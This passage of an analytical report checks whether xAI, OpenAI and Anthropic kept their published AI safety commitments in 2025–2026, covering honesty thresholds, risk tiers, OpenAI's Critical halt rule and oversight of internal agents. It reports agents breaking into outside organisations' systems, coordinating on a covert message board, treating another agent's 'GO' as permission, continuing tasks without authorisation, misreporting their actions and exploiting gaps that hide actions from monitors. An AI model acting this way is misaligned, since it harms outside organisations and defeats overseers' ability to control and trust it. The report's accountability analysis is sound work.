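According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. But xAI doesn't mention the threshold in the card. It says the result does "not currently pose serious concerns", because it doesn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considers the overall risk low because the model has weaker dangerous capabilities than its predecessor, Grok 4. xAI thinks some of the dishonesty may come from the model's safety training, which teaches it to answer every request that doesn't clearly call for something prohibited.

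This is partly reasonable. The MASK questions put the model in ordinary conversations, so the result may be weak evidence of how honestly it reports on a programming task. A weaker model can also do less damage if it escapes control.

But the sentence that sets the limit refers to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. In the same card, xAI says it reran most of Grok 4's tests because the new model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". xAI can't easily test the model because of this possible use and then dismiss the result because the use is unlikely. Gallagher also argues that loss of control is a greater danger in a model that acts as an agent. A coding agent can change files and run commands, so a false statement about what it has done could hide a real mistake.

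xAI's best defence in the framework itself is a general remark that it describes thresholds the company "may utilize". That wording is weak enough to undermine the whole document, but the sentence about MASK is specific and appears under the heading "Thresholds". The verdict for Grok Code Fast 1 is "broken". Of the four disputes, this is the clearest, because the company published both the limit and a score that exceeded it.

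xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher says had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". Those two descriptions don't fit together, because the threshold limits dishonesty. The 49% is probably the share of lies. xAI's card for the coding model also reports MASK results as dishonesty, and only a figure for lies could be "just below" xAI's limit. LLM Stats' *MASK*, a page that tracks results on the test, doesn't settle the matter. It gives the model a score of 51%, which could be what remains after subtracting 49% lies, or could itself be the share of lies.

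If 49% is the share of lies, xAI stayed within its limit by one percentage point. According to LLM Stats, MASK has 1,000 questions. If these are a random sample of the situations that might tempt a model to lie, the margin of error is about plus or minus three points, so the score does not show that the model's true rate is below half. But xAI's rule refers only to the score, so the likely verdict is "kept". If 49% is instead the share of honest answers, up to 51% could be lies, and xAI might have broken its limit a second time.

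The framework's only other numerical limit is that xAI's models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry. The model card for Grok Code Fast 1 reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a broader test, but gives no result for the internal question set. The model may well have met this limit too, but outsiders can't confirm it.

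These verdicts apply only to the August 2025 text. xAI published a successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 31 December 2025 (xAI, 2025), and issued a newer version in June 2026 (xAI, 2026). Newer models have to be judged against the version in force when xAI released them.

### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to comply with the law and separate from its Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI describes risk tiers from 1 to 3 and says that it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when it launches a model.

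OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of their system cards mentions the tiers.

California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law at least three times in 2026. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had published no assessment for loss of control.

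OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and published the results, including Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the California law. OpenAI also introduced it as a document about "specific regulatory obligations". If OpenAI made a promise in that framework, a test result under another policy fulfills the promise only if the result contains the same information.

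For two of the categories, the newer document's descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 are often almost identical to the older document's descriptions of High and Critical.

| Category | Tiers described | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | Tier 2 is close to High, and Tier 3 matches Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1 to 3 | For biology and chemistry, Tier 2 matches High and Tier 3 matches Critical |
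| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Only the part about AI self-improvement |

OpenAI did not label Astra as Tier 3 for cyber offence, but it published the Critical cybersecurity rating from which readers can work out the tier.

The complaint is weakest for harmful manipulation. Forlini writes that OpenAI promised to assign each new model a tier in all four categories, but the framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. More generally, OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and does not expressly promise to publish them.

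Forlini also says that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier. But the tables only describe and give examples of what a model can do, and in the section on safeguards, OpenAI makes a general promise not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. A missing tier therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI skipped a particular safeguard.

The complaint is much stronger for loss of control, because OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer reliably show whether it is escaping human control.

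A rating for AI self-improvement covers part of this risk, but it wouldn't show whether a model can hide what it is doing. After the Hugging Face breach in July, readers had good reason to ask whether Astra could hide its actions.

OpenAI's promise to publish details of its assessments also covers loss of control. If Forlini's description of the system cards is complete, OpenAI probably broke that promise for this category. The phrase "other reporting" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI published the details elsewhere, but it cited no such document in its reply to Fortune. For the other categories, the text only partly supports the Midas Project's accusation. No regulator is publicly known to have ruled on the accusation.

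### What a release record cannot show

Companies choose what to publish with a model release, so the accompanying documents don't show every test they ran. The public record would be the same whether Google wrote a thorough report on Deep Think and never released it, or ran a few quick checks and called them evaluations.

OpenAI's rule on misalignment depends on when large-scale internal use starts, so the release date may also be the wrong date to check. OpenAI didn't say when that use began for GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can't tell how long the model had been in use before OpenAI decided to treat it as High, or whether anyone at the company raised the missing safeguards at the time.

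Published test results may not exactly describe the model that people use. xAI tested Grok Code Fast 1's honesty on the final version, but tested its ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks on a version from shortly before release. The difference is probably small, but only xAI can check.

Ranking companies by their number of proven violations also risks rewarding those that publish the least. If xAI had left the 71.9% figure out of its card, critics could not have shown that it broke its limit. The verdict would have been "cannot be judged from public records", which sounds milder.

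The four disputes also cannot show how often companies break their rules. The Midas Project looks for apparent violations, so a count of its accusations would leave out releases that followed the rules and any violations that left no public trace.

Release records are least informative about the cases in which a rule works best. If a company withholds a model because it exceeds a limit, the company may not publish a system card, and outsiders may never learn that the model existed.

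## What companies did when a threshold was reached

In most of the disputes over releases, the company denied that its rule applied. That defence is weaker when the company itself announces that a model has reached a threshold, or that it can't rule this out. Anthropic made such an announcement in May 2025, and OpenAI made one in July 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI made another about its Critical level, where its own rules call for a halt.

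### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the day it released the model. Its policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. Under the policy, Anthropic had to treat such a model as if it had crossed the threshold.

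Some of the protections, including the classifiers and the rewards for reporting ways around them, guard against misuse, while others guard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. The weights are a very large file, so the limit gives Anthropic time to notice a theft.

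Anyone could test the classifiers by using the model and trying to get past them. Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the security controls, and Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier. The verdict on the misuse protections is "kept", but the security protections cannot be judged from public records.

Anthropic had the safeguards ready when it needed them, so it could follow the rule without withholding the model. The case is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if the safeguards had been months from ready.

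OpenAI's first case was in biology. In June 2025, it announced more testing and stronger safeguards because its models were approaching its High threshold for biology. It cites this step as a precedent in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July, it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and released it with the safeguards that High requires, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

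### The rule for Critical models

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires more than adding safeguards before a release. The company commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It would not need to stop if it had already specified them, but it had not published any as of April 2025. The framework lists required security practices for High models, including data encryption and regular outside audits, but has no equivalent list for Critical models.

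OpenAI did not update the framework before rating Astra as Critical, although it had expected to. This did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had forecast the update but not promised it. Without an update, the halt rule still applied as written in April 2025.

Models that have reached Critical, "or are forecasted to reach" it, also need additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

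### From 7 August to 3 September

OpenAI described the episode in posts dated 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covers the release. In the timeline, "workload" means any computing job, such as a training run or a test.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | After its agents break into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspends research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restores them case by case. |
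| After the breach, exact dates unpublished | OpenAI stops reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes overnight that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet its new security requirements. |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week stop. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold, as are many Astra workloads. |
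| 28 August | It restarts the large run. Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold. |
| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical and judges the model's safeguards sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | It starts the rollout with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers are to follow within days. |

The partial pause that OpenAI announced on 7 August, and the stricter controls that came with it, were clearly responses to the findings about Astra. The earlier two-week stop was not the halt that the framework requires. OpenAI's August post attributed its slower pace to both the Hugging Face breach and the findings about Astra, but in September the company dated the stop to the period after the breach. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also links the stop to the breach. The stop may have been over, or nearly over, by 7 August.

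Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Axios also reported that OpenAI always meant to release Astra eventually.

### Does "cannot rule out" trigger the halt?

Read literally, the framework requires a halt only if a model has the Critical ability. A model that the Safety Advisory Group has sent for deeper study might have it but isn't yet officially Critical, so the text gives OpenAI some room to keep testing Astra through August before deciding.

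The duty to add safeguards clearly did apply, because it covers models that OpenAI merely forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI acted quickly. On 7 August it reported that it had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and was setting up isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access.

OpenAI's earlier practice is evidence against reading the halt rule literally. It had treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had taken the same approach in August, the halt would have applied from the first day. Instead, it required its strictest security for Astra because the model might be Critical, but didn't treat the halt rule as triggered.

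Treating an uncertain case as High means adding safeguards, while treating one as Critical can mean stopping work on a company's most valuable product. OpenAI is entitled to read the rule literally, but that reading makes it weaker than readers of the company's earlier system cards might have expected. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a rating. If the rule applies only after a rating, a slow investigation delays the halt while the model remains just as dangerous.

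### Did all development stop?

OpenAI's framework requires a halt to "further development", but OpenAI did not halt it and never said that it had. On 7 August, it introduced its new controls as steps to ensure that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first news report, said that the pause covered only activities that fell short of the stricter requirements. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a 10 August press report on the US congressman's website, likewise described a halt to only some "internal activities".

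On 18 August OpenAI confirmed that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. The framework doesn't define "development", but a sensible reading allows this work, because a rule that stopped OpenAI from teaching Astra to refuse dangerous requests would make the model more dangerous.

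OpenAI described the work that continued as "smaller-scale training and evaluations". It was using some of this work to check its safeguards, but it didn't say that only safety work continued. On 28 August, four days before it published the rating, it restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. Training a successor to a model that may be Critical is further development on almost any reading.

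OpenAI doesn't say when it reached its conclusion about Astra's rating. In August it wrote that it had decided "last night", but on 1 September it wrote only that it had since gathered more evidence. If it already knew by 28 August that Astra was Critical, it restarted the run when the halt rule clearly applied, and only the exception for specified standards could justify the restart.

### Did OpenAI specify the Critical standards?

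OpenAI's best defence is the rule's exception, under which the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish them. OpenAI could argue that it followed the rule by writing new security requirements, pausing each activity that didn't meet them until it did, and letting the rest continue.

OpenAI's posts give this argument some support. By 18 August it required strict isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. It had also designed its networks so that a single breach wouldn't open a path to the internet. It delayed the largest runs until it had set "higher bars" for their training environment. On 1 September it said its safeguards at this level must cover both misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

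However, OpenAI doesn't make this argument in any of the three posts. It doesn't mention the halt rule or call its requirements a Critical standard. The descriptions are general and lack the measures of success a reader would need to tell whether a safeguard passes. OpenAI was still defining some of the requirements during August, while other Astra work continued. The rule requires standards for both safeguards and security controls, so having standards for security controls alone isn't enough to lift the halt.

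In 2025, Ailabwatch called the framework's High standard "super vague" because a duty to "sufficiently minimize" risk could apply to any level of danger. The criticism applies more strongly to the Critical model that OpenAI cleared for release on 1 September using the same phrase. If the standard at both levels is whatever makes the risk small enough, OpenAI can say it has specified a standard without having decided anything in advance.

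The halt rule therefore belongs under "cannot be judged from public records". OpenAI kept the rule if it had written adequate standards before the rule took effect, but broke it if it continued developing Astra after that point without them. Two dated internal documents would probably show which happened: the Critical standard, if one exists, and the advisory group's decision on Astra's rating. There is some public evidence against OpenAI, because it has not pointed to such a standard despite having good reason to do so if it had one.

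### Who approved the restart?

OpenAI hasn't named anyone. It says only that it restarted the run after the new requirements were in place.

Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group must review covered deployments, but it reviews models still in development only at checkpoints that OpenAI selects. The group may therefore not have had to review the restart of a training run. Even when it does review a decision, it can't block the chief executive.

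OpenAI promises to keep a record of the group's decisions and reasons. If the group reviewed the restart, an employee could probably learn what it recommended by requesting a summary. The public can't, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments but not for resuming training.

### The evidence behind the rating and the release

OpenAI deserves credit for the rating itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

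The published examples cover far fewer systems than the "many" in the first definition of Critical, so a company trying to avoid that rating could have argued that Astra did not meet the definition. OpenAI chose the stricter rating. But by 1 September it had restarted its largest run and believed its safeguards were ready, which made the choice easier than it would have been on 7 August.

A Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk on release as well as during development. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI relies on filters and account monitoring to catch those. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

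To test whether the model would act without permission, OpenAI recreated the kind of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. It gave the models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are strong evidence about that particular situation.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The institute stressed that these were simulations. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, even though OpenAI calls Astra its best-aligned model. OpenAI relies on monitoring that reasoning to catch Astra if its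 training fails, so better training may not have come with better monitoring.

OpenAI announced that the safeguards were sufficient while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. The framework sets no score the safeguards must reach, so outsiders can't tell whether this judgement was right.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped more work in September than it had over Astra, although no model had newly reached a threshold. On 20 September, during a training run, an agent that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. According to Mint, a monitor issued an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. It disclosed the incident on 25 September.

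OpenAI's framework did not expressly require it to pause work. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The case that a pause was necessary is stronger for a Critical model, because such a model needs sufficient safeguards throughout development and OpenAI had just learned that one of them had failed. It is unclear whether the agent that escaped was a Critical model. OpenAI described it as an internal research model and did not give its rating in the accounts of the incident.

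The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it made the necessary repairs before resuming. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, OpenAI describes its new approach as training and testing in offline environments.

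OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

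This pause is good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work after a visible failure, but weaker evidence that it will follow its halt rule. OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when the repairs were good enough, and it could have chosen differently without clearly breaking its framework.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI had found problems with Astra in its own tests. A different model had escaped its network restrictions a week earlier.

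Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when that could be unsafe, or gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. These results may be connected, since a model that learns to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another one. Jain said OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

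OpenAI has not given GPT-6.1 Astra's rating in its public explanations, so it is unclear whether a written rule required the company to hold the model back. If the model was as good at hacking as its predecessor, it qualified as Critical, and OpenAI needed safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself. One way to meet that requirement under the framework is to show that the model consistently follows instructions. The test results would have weakened that argument, though OpenAI could still have relied on monitoring or restricted access. If the model was below High, the framework had little bearing on the decision.

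OpenAI's decision is best described as voluntary but consistent with the framework's aims. OpenAI didn't present it as an application of the framework. Jain referred to the company's bar for safety and alignment, for which OpenAI published no score. Giving up a launch planned for the following month had a commercial cost. But OpenAI had business as well as safety reasons to wait, because customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.

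OpenAI may still release GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, perhaps for later versions of GPT-6. On 18 November OpenAI still named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", which suggests a delay more than a cancellation. If OpenAI releases the model or a successor, outsiders will need its results on scope and honesty to tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standards.

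## Human oversight of the companies' own AI agents

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission. An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and can do a lot of damage before anyone looks at what it is doing. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing. One break-in went unnoticed for eight days, and another for at least twelve weeks.

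### What the companies had said before July 2026

The most specific statement came from OpenAI's March 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*. *A provider published its internal alignment-monitoring dashboard. Take the gift* (2026), from the newsletter EverythingThreads, describes the post as unusually candid. According to AI News, OpenAI had a second model read the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and assign a severity level "within 30 minutes of completion". If the model found a possible anomaly, the system alerted safety and security staff.

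That puts a human on the loop, but late. If an agent does something harmful in the first ten minutes of a six-hour task, the rating could come more than six hours after the harm.

| Company and date | What it published | What this promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A list of safeguards it might use, including human approval of an agent's actions | Only intent, since OpenAI may choose other safeguards |
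| OpenAI, March 2026 | A model rates coding sessions "within 30 minutes of completion" and alerts staff | Monitoring after the event |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety reviews for large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | A review of the model, without approval of its actions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A plan to log critical development work and describe the monitoring of its systems in Risk Reports | Record-keeping and disclosure |

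None of these statements promised that a person would approve an agent's actions in advance. OpenAI's March post also covered only coding agents, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test.

### Hugging Face: staff saw the signs

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution, but the agents kept trying. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they left one another notes on a shared internal service and then looked for the answers on other companies' systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

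The longer technical report that OpenAI published with the post shows how much its staff knew along the way.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using the improvised message board and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
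| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the shared service, and take it offline. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. Agents are back on the internet the next day. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
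| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day. |

iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the threat was over and the FBI already knew about it. OpenAI's dates fit that account, with eight days between the first break-in and the alert. The alert was about an attack on OpenAI itself.

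But people had noticed the earlier stages. On 27 June the responders had an alert and knew that agents were using the service to communicate and move around the network. They could have stopped the test but decided to let it continue, so a faster alarm would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

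The agents' messages also show that training had taught one agent something about needing permission, but not enough about who could give it. The agent hesitated because it recognised that it had no authority to harm a real company's systems. When another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation. Some other agents saw what was happening and refused to take part.

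The breach did not clearly violate any promise OpenAI had published. OpenAI's March post did not cover these tests, and its Preparedness Framework does not clearly require safeguards against misalignment during a test. The breach mainly showed that OpenAI had promised little about supervising agents outside everyday coding.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

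Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. The earliest incidents date from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before anyone at either company noticed.

No person intervened in any of the six runs, so it was left to the models to stop themselves:

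- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one organisation in four runs. It recognised each time that the target was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

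Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. This is a fair explanation of the cause, at least for the runs in which the model never correctly concluded where it was. It doesn't excuse the lack of supervision, because a human supervisor should catch a wrongly configured test. Anthropic accepts that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

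Anthropic also describes its review as proactive. No victim had complained, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. But Anthropic started looking only after a rival was publicly embarrassed, and might otherwise have found the incidents much later or not at all. It then moved quickly, notifying Irregular and trying to contact all three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and telling the public on 30 July.

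Anthropic promised in a post to expand its continuous monitoring of test records, but didn't give a deadline there or say what share of its tests the monitoring would cover.

### The Medicare portal and the month of silence

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

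Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, during a review of its models' past activity. That was 54 days after the breach, and OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the agency.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI wrote on 10 September to an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and on 15 September they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

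The agency was also slow, but its delay accounts for about five of the 35 days between OpenAI's discovery and the portal's closure. For the other 30, the government didn't know about a weakness in its own system that OpenAI had found, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That might justify waiting a few days, but it is a poor reason to wait a month, because a short warning would have let the agency close the portal while OpenAI kept investigating. Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't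 sent the email.

OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare case wasn't among them. Cases that affect outsiders go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", under which it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. That timing applies to telling the public, not the victim. Australian officials weren't pressing for publicity. Two days after the framework was published, Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would seek a promise from OpenAI not to go public without mutual agreement.

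OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025 and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by the time of the hearing.

| Incident | Break-in | Company noticed | Time unnoticed | Who reported it |
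|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | 8 days | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI later identified its agents as the cause |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April for the earliest | 23 to 24 July | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | OpenAI told the agency 30 days later, and the prime minister told the public |

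This section covers only the cases the public knows about. In another of them, agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. If OpenAI's staff hadn't talked, the public might have learned about the wiki much later.

### Thirty minutes to raise the alarm, thirty more to stop

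When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company wasn't using its best oversight tool, automated monitors that read agents' reasoning. Before July it had these monitors in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but OpenAI wrote that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

After the breach, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all training and testing with tools for its most capable models, and on 26 August it set out how quickly staff should respond. OpenAI has "a goal" of notifying staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are "expected to pause" the activity.

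The second half of this promise is more valuable than the first. On 27 June, on-call staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

The promise is still weaker than it appears from its numbers, because it is a goal rather than a guarantee, and time is counted only from when the monitor finds something. The duty to pause also depends on the alert's severity rating, so a dangerous event that is rated too low might not trigger a pause.

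OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation by looking specifically for the kinds of behaviour in that incident, so it may do worse at detecting behaviour that OpenAI hasn't anticipated. A page would also have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

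The promise was tested in practice within a month, when an agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The first half of the system worked well. The monitor raised an alert well within 30 minutes, and Mediafax reports that a person began examining it three minutes later.

OpenAI didn't keep the second half of the promise. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, roughly two hours later than the promise allowed.

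On the available evidence, OpenAI kept its promise to alert staff but broke its promise to pause, in the only case whose timing is public. OpenAI could argue that the 30-minute limit applies only to the most severe alerts, and the news reports don't give this alert's rating. But OpenAI's own example of a severe alert is a breach of a critical security boundary, and its safety case for the run assumed that the agent couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the times.

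In other cases, the 30-minute limit may never have begun to run. OpenAI found that more agents had reached outside services through the same kind of gap, and that its monitors hadn't always given these events the expected severity rating. Sometimes the monitoring system treated an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for as a sign that it hadn't reached an outside service at all. The limit also doesn't protect against an agent the monitor can't see, which was the danger in one of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found.

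In August OpenAI had already said that it was working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. People would then have a smaller role in stopping an agent, but they could still decide whether to restart it. That may be better, since on 20 September a person was paying attention within minutes but the decision took hours.

### When software gives the approval

Companies make a stronger promise to customers, which is to keep a human in the loop. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask the user before taking consequential actions, such as buying something. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asks before it changes files or runs most commands.

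Users can loosen these approval requirements. Both companies now offer settings for their coding agents in which a second model reviews many of the actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Offering these settings doesn't break a company's promise, because the customer chooses to use them, but the customer then at best watches the actions instead of approving them.

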